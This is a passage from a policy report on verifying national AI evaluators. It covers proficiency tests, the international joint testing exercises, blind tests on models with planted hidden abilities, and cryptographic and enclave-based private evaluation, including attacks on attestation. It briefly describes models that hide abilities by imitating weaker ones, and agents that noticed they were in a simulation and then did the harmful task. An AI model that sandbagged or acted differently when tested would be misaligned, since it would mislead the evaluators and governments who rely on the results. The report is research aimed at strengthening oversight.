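Frequent revision of the standard also complicates follow-ups. The IAEA judges a host's progress on old findings against the safety standards that applied at the first mission, even if stricter ones have appeared since. This is fair to the host, which should not fail for missing standards that did not yet exist. But an AI evaluator could then close every finding and still be unsafe by current standards. The reviewers should report separately on whether the evaluator did what the first team asked and whether its methods, elicitation and containment meet the standard in force on the day of the visit.

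## Testing the evaluators on shared problems

A review team that reads ten files learns how an evaluator worked last year, but it needs clearance for some of the material. Another way to judge competence is a proficiency test, in which several national evaluators work separately on the same model and the same questions, and their answers are compared. If the questions are harmless, the test can be run without giving anyone access to secret files.

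Harmless questions can be a useful test of evaluators because much of an evaluator's skill has little to do with how dangerous the subject is. Whether the questions concern school arithmetic or nerve agents, staff have to install the model correctly, write prompts that bring out its ability, allow it enough attempts, grade its answers and estimate a margin of error. An institute that installs the model badly for an arithmetic test would probably do so for a nerve agent test too. Institutes can also publish everything they did in the arithmetic test, because the prompts are of no use to a criminal.

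### How measurement laboratories compare results

National metrology institutes maintain each country's standards for mass, length, voltage and other quantities. In 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 states signed a mutual recognition arrangement so that each country would accept the others' calibration certificates. Each institute declares what it can measure and how precisely. Experts from other institutes examine these claims, and the ones they accept go into a public database kept by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Each institute must also run a quality system that outsiders review, and take part in comparisons with other institutes.

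In a comparison, a pilot laboratory sends round an object such as a steel weight or an electrical resistor. Each institute measures it and reports a value with an uncertainty before seeing anyone else's result. The participants then agree on a reference value and publish how far each named institute's value was from it. If a result looks odd, the pilot may ask the institute to check its arithmetic but does not reveal whether the result was too high or too low, so the institute cannot adjust its answer towards the others.

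As in medicines inspection, recognition covers one kind of work at a time, so an institute that measures mass well is not recognized for measuring voltage on that basis.

AI evaluators can copy an open model exactly, which gives them an advantage over metrologists, whose steel weights can get scratched in transit. But the software around the model can still change how it behaves. The organiser should give every institute a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters and a few prompts with known outputs, so that each can confirm it is testing the same system.

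### Scoring a result with its margin of error

Laboratories often score a proficiency test with a number called E_n:

E_n = (institute's result − reference value) ÷ √(institute's uncertainty² + reference uncertainty²)

The bottom line is the combined uncertainty, and both uncertainties are normally 95% margins. A score between −1 and 1 passes. Suppose the organiser has established that a model succeeds on 62% of a set of tasks, plus or minus 5 points, and three institutes report their own figures:

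| Institute | Reported success rate | Difference from 62% | Combined uncertainty | E_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% ± 6 | −7 | 7.8 | −0.90 | Pass |
| B | 48% ± 6 | −14 | 7.8 | −1.79 | Fail |
| C | 48% ± 14 | −14 | 14.9 | −0.94 | Pass |

B and C found the same success rate, but C passed because it reported a wider margin of error. An institute that expects to do badly could always pass by reporting a wide margin, so the organiser has to judge precision too. It could set a maximum margin in advance, perhaps 7 points, in which case C would fail. It should also check that each margin is believable. With independent tasks and a success rate of 48%, a margin of 14 points corresponds to about 50 tasks and a margin of 6 to about 270. If B had run only 50 tasks, its claim of ±6 would be wrong whatever its score.

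A's pass also has a weakness. Suppose a government requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds on more than 60% of these tasks. The model is probably above that threshold, but A's headline figure is below it. Officials who use A's results should therefore consider the top of its range, 61%, as well as the middle.

Combining scores from repeated rounds reveals when an institute's results are consistently low, even if it passes each round. An institute that scored −0.90 in three independent rounds would pass every time, but its combined score would be −0.90 × √3, or about −1.6. An organiser that kept only the three passes would miss this pattern.

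### One model and three institutes

The international network of AI institutes has published three joint testing exercises. It designed them to improve methods and did not grade its members, but they show what a proficiency test would have to deal with.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first joint exercise in October and November 2024, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Public tests were enough to expose large differences between the institutes. The figures below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

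| Institute | School arithmetic | Reading comprehension | Prompting on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On the arithmetic test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their scores differed by more than six points. The teams shared code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on output length. Singapore then corrected its score.

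Working together was sensible in an exercise meant to improve methods, but under the metrologists' rules, 89.9% would have remained Singapore's recorded result. A proficiency test should publish both the original and corrected figures, because a foreign government wants to know that the institute made the mistake and was able to find and fix it.

The gap was wider on the reading test, where the American team spent extra time on its prompts and scored 9.4 points above the British team. If the American result were the reference value and the published margins were 95% margins, Britain's E_n would be about −19. The institutes had varied their prompts on purpose, so this does not mean that the British did poor work. It shows that the margin of ±0.4 covered only chance variation from question to question and left out the choice of prompt, which mattered far more. An official who read "73.3 ± 0.4"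 would have been badly misled about what the model could do.

The United States also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, which led to the next exercise.

### Ten languages and a lenient grader

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, and the network published the results in February 2025. It tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to get help with crimes, invasions of privacy or copyright violations, or to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Another language model graded the answers, and people at each institute then graded them again.

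In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human graders found an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable, and 74% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English. The human and automated graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages.

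In the Japanese institute's results, the automated grader passed many answers that people judged unacceptable but never rejected one that people accepted. In one set of 400 answers from the first model, people judged 81 unacceptable, and the automated grader passed 40 of them. For the second model, it passed 19 of the 30 that people judged unacceptable. Across the exercise, the most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The Japanese graders could see the automated verdicts as they worked, which may have drawn them towards agreement, so the real gap could be larger.

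Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests to see whether a different computing set-up would change the results. Results could therefore be compared between institutes in only those two languages.

Some of the shared questions had no single right answer. One prompt asked for help with infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a helpful answer would be legal there. An organiser has to settle such cases before the test, or it will mark an institute down for an answer that is correct under its own country's law.

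A smaller part of the exercise dealt with hacking. Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 security challenges, producing about 800 samples, and on a private French set, producing about 130,000. The institutes agreed on their prompts at the start, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time afterwards. But if everyone uses the same prompts, the results cannot show which teams are good at elicitation. A proficiency test should therefore fix the model and the questions but let each institute write its own prompts.

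### Agents, and faults in the test itself

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents and was the largest. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The agents had simulated tools, such as an email account or a payment system. They had to refuse harmful tasks, ignore malicious instructions hidden in files, and handle private data carefully.

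The agents did badly in the tests reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The larger of the two models behaved safely on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 14% to 35%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for every model or kind of task. Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so most of the smaller differences mean little. The two automated graders disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later ran their own test on data leaks because the agents had mishandled private data even without an attack.

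Britain led the work on hacking. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They began from common settings, with ten attempts at each task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings:

| Setting | Effect on the results |
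|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls randomness | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F barely changed |
| Token budget doubled to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty shrank over the first five, then levelled off |
| Extra instructions on how to reason | No clear gain, and lower average scores on Intercode |
| One programming tool removed | A small drop; the agents found workarounds but used many more tokens |

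The choice of test mattered more than any of these. Model E solved about 68% of Intercode and 11% of Cybench. Temperature affected E more than F, probably because only F had other settings that limited how varied its answers could be. The detailed analysis shows this difference, but the list of key findings mistakenly names F as the sensitive model. UK AISI's official summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the mistake, so an evaluator that followed it would adjust the wrong model.

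Faults in the test environment were another source of error. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser.

Each institute changed different settings, so we cannot tell from their scores which one was best at testing. The scores do help an organiser decide what to ask for, which should include every institute's temperature, token budget, number of attempts and environment faults along with its score, much as the network's best practice guidance now recommends.

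### Who ran the models

A proficiency test is only informative about institutes that do the measuring themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what all ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. France, South Korea, Australia and the EU AI Office ran some tests as well. The published record shows no case of Kenya or Canada running a model.

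Both countries did substantial work. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, and Canada translated and analysed several languages. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles, or whether they ran tests that nobody recorded. Governments still have no evidence either way on whether the Kenyan institute could test a model by itself.

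In a proper test, each institute would carry out the whole evaluation, from installing the model to writing the report. The organiser could lend computing power to those without enough, provided its staff did not help with the work. Otherwise a small institute may appear competent because a larger one did the difficult part.

### Why a low reading is the dangerous one

E_n treats high and low errors alike. That suits a steel weight, because an error in one direction hurts the customer and an error in the other hurts the shopkeeper. In a test of dangerous abilities, however, a reading that is too high may delay a harmless product or burden it with unnecessary safeguards, while one that is too low may lead a government to approve the sale of a dangerous model.

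Careless testing also underestimates a model's abilities more often than it overestimates them. Singapore's software failed to recognise some correct answers, the basic British prompts lowered the reading score by almost ten points, and a misnamed file made a solvable task look too hard. Weak elicitation also lowers scores, which makes a capable model look safe. A few mistakes raise scores instead, such as tuning prompts on the questions later used for scoring.

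Language can cause the same error. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents in ten languages besides English, and all of the agents scored lower than in English, by between 8.8 and 18.4 points. An institute that measured hacking ability only in its national language might underestimate how much the model could help an English-speaking criminal. With safeguards, testing only in English can underestimate the risk. In the second joint exercise, attempts to trick one model into ignoring its instructions succeeded 26% of the time in English and 64% in Japanese.

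An agent can also look well behaved because it is incapable. The Canadian team noticed that hidden malicious instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English. The team attributed this to the agents' difficulty following Farsi instructions and using translated tools, and expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

The organiser should use the highest score that survives checking as the reference value, rather than the average of the participants' results, which laboratories often use. Suppose five institutes report success rates of 48%, 50%, 52%, 55% and 71%. The average is 55%, so the institute that reported 71% looks like an outlier. But if the model really solved 71% of the tasks, that institute is right and the other four failed to bring out the model's ability. To check the highest score, the organiser should read that institute's transcripts for leaked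 answers or generous grading. Since the tasks are harmless, the other institutes can read the transcripts too and learn what they missed.

The pass mark could be one-sided as well. A score below −1 would fail, while a score above 1 would lead to a check of the transcripts.

### Models with planted abilities

Even the best score in a group may be too low, because every institute may have missed the same thing. A blind test avoids this by using models whose properties the organiser knows and the institutes don't. The organiser trains an open model to have a harmless ability that doesn't normally show. For example, the model might translate an invented language fluently after a certain phrase, but otherwise respond as if it couldn't. The institute receives the model without being told about this training and reports what it can do.

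Some of the models should be unaltered, or an institute could succeed by always reporting an alteration. If the organiser sends six models and tosses a coin to decide whether to alter each, an institute that guesses has a 1 in 64 chance of classifying all six correctly. The organiser should report missed alterations and false alarms separately, since missing an alteration is the more dangerous mistake.

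Researchers, including teams at Anthropic and Britain's AISI, have run exercises like this as games in which one team alters the models and another examines them. Teams with access to a model's weights and training data have mostly found the planted goal, but this has proved harder for teams that could only talk to the model. Hidden ability is more difficult to detect, because a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one can go undetected by tests based only on its answers. A little further training on correct examples tends to bring the ability back, but it can also improve an honest model, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything.

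These games tested methods and did not compare national evaluators. None of the network's three exercises had a planted answer, though the members could add one with modest effort. The results also give the organiser a reason to record what access each institute had, because an institute with only a chat window may fail simply for lack of access. If an institute fails with full access to the weights, it probably lacks skill.

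The organiser must keep the answers secret until every institute has reported, and should replace the models after each round. It should also not announce in advance which type of ability is being tested, so that institutes cannot prepare specially for it.

### The EU's peer review of finished evaluations

The EU has tried another way of judging evaluators, in which they review one another's completed work. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reports that a network of evaluators reviewed third-party assessments of models at a workshop around the beginning of May 2025, while leading AI companies watched. The European Commission told EU lawmakers that the results would inform an implementing act (secondary legislation) on how to conduct model evaluations under the AI Act. The Commission planned no further workshops.

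A review of this kind can catch errors that a score would not reveal. An institute may report an accurate success rate but draw the wrong conclusion from it, for instance that a model is harmless because it failed a test much harder than the real task. Another evaluator who reads the whole report may notice the mistake. But a reader who had only the report, without the code and transcripts, would probably have missed a fault like Singapore's.

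The workshop also made confidentiality harder to maintain. According to Bertuzzi, peer reviews might worsen the companies' existing concerns. Leaks are the usual risk, but an independent evaluator may also have a rival developer as a customer. The first evaluator may also want to protect its methods from the other evaluators, which compete with it for contracts.

Shared problems avoid most of this difficulty. If the evaluators first reviewed one another's reports on an open model, they could exchange code, prompts and transcripts freely without revealing any company's secrets. The Commission could then limit confidential reviews to a few evaluations of commercial models, and give them to a small number of reviewers it had checked for conflicts of interest.

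### What a good score leaves open

An institute that does well on harmless tasks, such as testing arithmetic, may not do well on dangerous ones. The skills overlap fairly well for hacking, because public challenges require many of the same steps as a real attack. However, AISI's incident in July 2026 showed that an evaluator can be skilled at such tests and still fail to contain them. The overlap is weaker for biology, where an evaluator needs to know which steps of a laboratory procedure are hard for a novice and may have to study people attempting it with a model's help.

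States can narrow this gap by adding tasks that more closely resemble the dangerous ones, such as difficult but harmless laboratory procedures. A few cleared reviewers could also watch an institute run one dangerous test, under the rules of the restricted tier.

Another limitation is that the models named in the exercises date from 2024 and are much weaker than those governments worry about now. A stronger model may need different elicitation and may be better at recognising a test. Some agents in the third exercise already remarked that they were in a simulation and then carried out the harmful task. An institute's score from two years ago, on a model two generations old, is therefore poor evidence that it can test the next release.

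Skill also doesn't give an institute the power to obtain models for testing. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The American national evaluator could therefore match the reference value in every round of a proficiency test and still not receive the model it most needs to test.

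## Proving test results with cryptography and secure hardware

Proficiency tests can show that a national evaluator knows how to measure a model, but not that it ran a particular test on an unreleased model or reported the result correctly. Foreign reviewers could check this by repeating the test, but they would need the model and the questions, which are both sensitive. Cryptography and secure hardware offer ways to prove that the test was run and reported correctly while keeping the model and questions secret. The main tools are commitments, trusted execution environments and zero-knowledge proofs. National evaluators could start using commitments now, but the other two still have serious limits.

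### Fixing a test in advance

A commitment fixes a piece of information without revealing it. To make one, the evaluator runs its test set through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing one letter of one question changes the whole fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the evaluator publishes the fingerprint in March and shows a reviewer the test in June, the reviewer can hash the file again and confirm that it hasn't changed since March.

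Hashing alone does not hide a file whose contents are easy to guess. If an evaluator committed to a whole-number score between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The evaluator therefore adds a long random number, called a salt, before hashing, and keeps the salt secret until it reveals the file. Test questions need salts too, because a developer could otherwise hash thousands of published questions and find out which ones the evaluator had borrowed.

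The evaluator can also commit to a test set so that it can later reveal one question and keep the rest hidden. It salts and hashes each question separately, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, forming a Merkle tree, until a single fingerprint remains, which it publishes. To open one question out of 400, the evaluator reveals the question, its salt and about nine other hashes. Anyone can then use these to recompute the published fingerprint.

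None of this requires special hardware. If an evaluator published a fingerprint of each protocol before the test and of each report on completion, reviewers who opened the file a year later could tell whether anyone had changed either document. The dated list of fingerprints would also make it harder to remove a test from the inventory after an embarrassing result. But an evaluator can also publish a fingerprint of a false report, so reviewers need other evidence that the test took place.

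### A computer that can prove what it ran

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that runs a program privately and can attest to which program ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise the chip's signature. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that owns the computer sees only scrambled data. The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the list of hashes to produce the attestation.

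An attestation is useful only to people who know what the software it identifies does, since an enclave could correctly attest to a program that sends the test questions to the developer. Both sides therefore need to inspect the source code, or have someone they trust inspect it. They then build the program themselves and check that its hash matches the one in the attestation. They also send the chip a fresh random number to include in its signed reply, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

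Developers and evaluators may not want to show each other all their code, because a developer's code for running a model can contain trade secrets and an evaluator's grading code can reveal the test. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Software would then confirm that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

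### Proving a result without showing the inputs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s, and arms-control researchers later applied it to verifying nuclear warheads. Inspectors want to know that each warhead they count is real, but a detailed image would reveal its design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed that the host country privately load a set of detectors with the negative of a neutron image of a genuine warhead. When inspectors image an object with those detectors, a genuine warhead fills in the negative and leaves a uniform picture, while a fake leaves visible marks.

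The host might load some detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the inspectors also use a warhead they already trust, and toss a coin to decide which set of detectors goes with which object. In each round, doctored detectors have a 50% chance of being used on the trusted warhead, which would expose the cheating. After ten rounds, a cheating host would have less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping detection. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI verification may be a suitable research topic for rivals, citing joint US-Soviet work on nuclear verification during the Cold War as a precedent.

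In AI, the prover would show that the model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer to a certain question. Running a model consists mostly of multiplications and additions. The prover writes these as equations and produces a short proof that they all hold, which a verifier can check without seeing the model's weights. Unlike an attestation, the proof doesn't depend on trusting a chip manufacturer.

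Proving a model's work cryptographically takes a great deal of computing. A single pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, needs more than 100 million multiplications, according to *NanoZK* (2026), which describes a way to prove a model's work layer by layer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, though checking the proof took only about two seconds. For a 13-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove each token of the answer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days to prove.

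At that rate, a test with 400 such answers would take one machine about 20 years. If each answer were a single token, as in a multiple-choice test, it would take less than four days. Zero-knowledge proofs may therefore become practical for short tests of small models well before they do for the long tasks that evaluators set for agents.

*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that needs much less computation. It commits to all the intermediate values of a run in about 6 milliseconds, then opens a random sample for checking. Its cryptographic guarantee is weaker, and each check reveals a few of the model's weights to the verifier, which would add up over many checks.

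Zero-knowledge proofs also protect only one side's secrets from the other. *NanoZK* hides the weights from an auditor, but a developer that runs the model to produce the proof sees the dangerous test questions. A national evaluator that held the weights could run the model and prove the result to foreign reviewers without revealing the weights or the questions, but developers rarely hand over the weights of their best models. When the evaluator and the developer both have secrets to protect, an enclave is more practical.

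### One private evaluation, step by step

Suppose a national evaluator has 400 secret hacking questions whose answers a program can check, and a developer has an unreleased model. They agree with foreign reviewers that a model needs extra safeguards if it solves more than 60 of the questions.

| Step | What happens | National evaluator learns | Developer learns | Foreign reviewers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
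| Commit | The evaluator publishes fingerprints of the questions and grading program; the developer publishes one of the model | The model's fingerprint | The test's fingerprints | All the fingerprints |
| Load | Each side checks the enclave's attestation, then sends in its encrypted files | Which software is running | Which software is running | Which software is running |
| Run | The model answers the questions and the program grades them | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
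| Attest | The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, questions and grading program | That the result belongs to this model | That the result belongs to this test | That both are the ones fixed in advance |
| Release | The enclave sends out the result | Whether the model solved more than 60, and its answers | Whether the model solved more than 60 | Whether the model solved more than 60 |
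| Spot check | Reviewers draw 20 questions at random and the evaluator opens them | Which questions it can no longer keep fully secret | Nothing | One cleared reviewer sees the 20 questions; the others get that reviewer's verdict |

The evaluator has to commit to its questions before the run, or it could choose them after seeing the answers. The reviewers should draw their 20 questions only after the run, because an evaluator that knew the draw could put its best questions in those places. If 40 of the 400 questions were unsuitable, a random draw of 20 would include at least one of them 88% of the time. The enclave computes the test's fingerprint from the questions it receives, so the reviewers know that the questions they open were part of the run.

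Releasing only whether the model passed the threshold hides its score only if the parties limit how often they ask. If they can change the threshold each time, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find the score to the nearest percentage point. The parties should fix the threshold in advance and number every run in a public log. Without the log, a state could test ten slightly different versions of a model and publish only the result that stayed below the threshold of 60.

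The evaluator should receive the model's answers even though nobody else does. The institutes needed transcripts to trace Singapore's low arithmetic score to its software. An enclave running that software would have produced a valid attestation of the wrong score. If the evaluator finds such a fault, it can correct the grading program, publish a new fingerprint and rerun the test, leaving both runs in the log.

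### Working prototypes

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried part of this process in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software. They used harmless substitutes for the secrets, with GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a dangerous test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on and approving the computation.

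In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype they built at Cambridge University. It produces a signed statement linking a test result to the hashes of the model and test, and publishes that statement in a public log. They tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Their enclave worked only on an ordinary processor, which runs language models much more slowly than the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers use.

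| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Similar processor without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the same work on an unprotected processor and about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper puts the GPU figure at 21.7 times, but its own prices show that this number compares an unprotected processor with a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

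The model in the enclave also scored only 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The paper attributes the difference to the compression and to a lower limit on text length. A government that relied on the enclave score would have underestimated the model, even though the attestation was valid.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Google DeepMind had gone further and used a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model ran in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's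 national evaluator ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot in which neither tester could see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. The pilot shows that a national evaluator and a large developer can both get their lawyers and security staff to approve such a test. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle now. They put the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia and was not measured in the pilot. They published no test scores.

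The pilot also fell short of the full design. Rewriting Google's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild every layer of the software to check its hash, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation. Google therefore controlled the model, the computer and part of the checking process. AVERI may reasonably have trusted Google not to cheat, but a rival government would have little reason to trust a state that controlled all three.

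### Whoever holds the machine can attack it

The case for enclaves rests on the assumption that the computer's owner cannot break into one without the chip manufacturer's help. Two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that this assumption is too optimistic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that in both, the attacker inserts a small device between the computer's memory and its slot. Current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, which lets the attacker extract secrets. The TEE.fail researchers built their device for less than $1,000. They extracted the keys that sign attestations, and could then run a program on a GPU without protection and still pass Nvidia's checks.

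The theft of attestation keys is especially serious for peer evaluation because a state with a stolen key could forge proof that its model had passed a test it never took, whereas a leak would expose a test or a model. The assessed state would probably own the machine, so it would have the time and access it needed to extract the key.

*TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes for this kind of physical attack is not realistic as of 2026, because manufacturers would have to change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Intel and AMD both regard such attacks as outside what their enclaves are meant to resist, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

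States can reduce the risk by controlling who touches the machine, since the attacks require someone to install a device. They could put it in a neutral country, or let both sides inspect it, seal it and watch it by camera. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. Repeating the test makes forgery harder, but the model or the questions could leak from each extra machine. This approach therefore suits open models and harmless questions better than a secret test of biological weapons knowledge.

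### How close the technology is

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged secure evaluation "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests, but doubted that existing hardware could withstand a well-resourced state. The attacks of 2025 later bore out that doubt. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a reliable way to confirm that two computations used the same model was one to four years away, and warned that even these basic guarantees could take several years if the flaws in existing chips could not be repaired.

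Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. The paper describes six independent ways for states to verify each other's claims about large-scale AI. Three rely on technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. These need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

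Enclaves are also limited by the size of the model being tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that GPU enclaves did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, and described them as better suited to limited checks on a single one. The H100 in Google's pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 of them. Trask and colleagues name large clusters of enclaves as their next step. For now, a state could use an enclave to prove results for a small commercial model, but probably not for the largest models, which worry other governments most.

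Researchers are also designing hardware that would not rely on the AI chip's own security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate secure device that would let each side learn only the final result of an evaluation. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers so that inspectors could check it later.

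Interest in the field is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on such methods in May 2026 (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). Experts from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing, the general name for enclave technology, fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Priorities*). They were thinking mainly of protection against theft, but developers that adopt enclaves for that reason would also make private evaluations easier to set up.

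### What a valid proof leaves out

Even perfect hardware would prove only that a certain program produced a certain result, not that the test was a good one. Baker and colleagues point out that even if states can verify that a model scores below a certain level, they need a separate analysis to show that the rule addresses the risk. A quiz on textbook biology could produce a valid attestation but reveal little about whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. Reviewers can ask biologists to judge the questions in the spot check, which no cryptographic method can do.

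The elicitation might also be weak. An evaluator can run every question once with a basic prompt, get a low score and prove that the score is real. Reviewers could also require the enclave to attest to the number of attempts and the computing budget, which would expose the most cursory tests. They would still have to judge whether a skilled team could have got better results from the model.

Good elicitation is also harder inside an enclave, because staff often change their approach after reading the model's answers, or train the model further. Scher and Thiergart note that both sides would have to specify in advance which code to allow and what the evaluator may see, which is complicated when the evaluator's approach keeps changing. They think human inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust may work better for such tests.

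An enclave without internet access would have kept AISI's agents away from real targets in July 2026, but it would also have made the test less realistic. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also stop a model that tried to alter its test environment, because the software's hash would no longer match. But in the process they describe, the chip hashes the software as it loads, so the enclave would need further checks to detect a change made during the run.

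The tested model may differ from the one on sale. A developer could submit a weaker version, and the attestation would correctly identify that version. To show that the two models match, the developer could also run its commercial service in enclaves that compare the model's fingerprint with the tested model's. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to do this and to attach a certificate to each answer a customer receives. Moving an entire commercial service into enclaves would take much more work than running one test there.

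Changing a single weight also changes a model's fingerprint, and developers often adjust a model between the evaluator's test and the release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of changes that could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. An easier option is for evaluators to repeat some questions on the public service and compare the scores. Similar scores would not prove that the models are identical, and the questions would no longer be secret from the developer.

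Finally, an attestation can give reviewers a reliable date on which the evaluator knew that a model had crossed the threshold, but it cannot show that anyone acted on the result. Reviewers would still have to read correspondence and interview the people involved to find out what the evaluator told the government and whether officials delayed the release or asked for better safeguards.

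## What consequences follow a review, and whether peer review improves regulators

Suppose reviewers establish that a national evaluator found a dangerous capability and that ministers let the model go on sale anyway. Whether the ministers act differently next time depends largely on what the finding costs them. In other fields, a peer review can have four main kinds of consequence:

| Consequence | Where states use it | What pushes the assessed state to improve | Main weakness |
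|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Nuclear security | Its own officials want to fix the fault | They can ignore the advice without anyone noticing |
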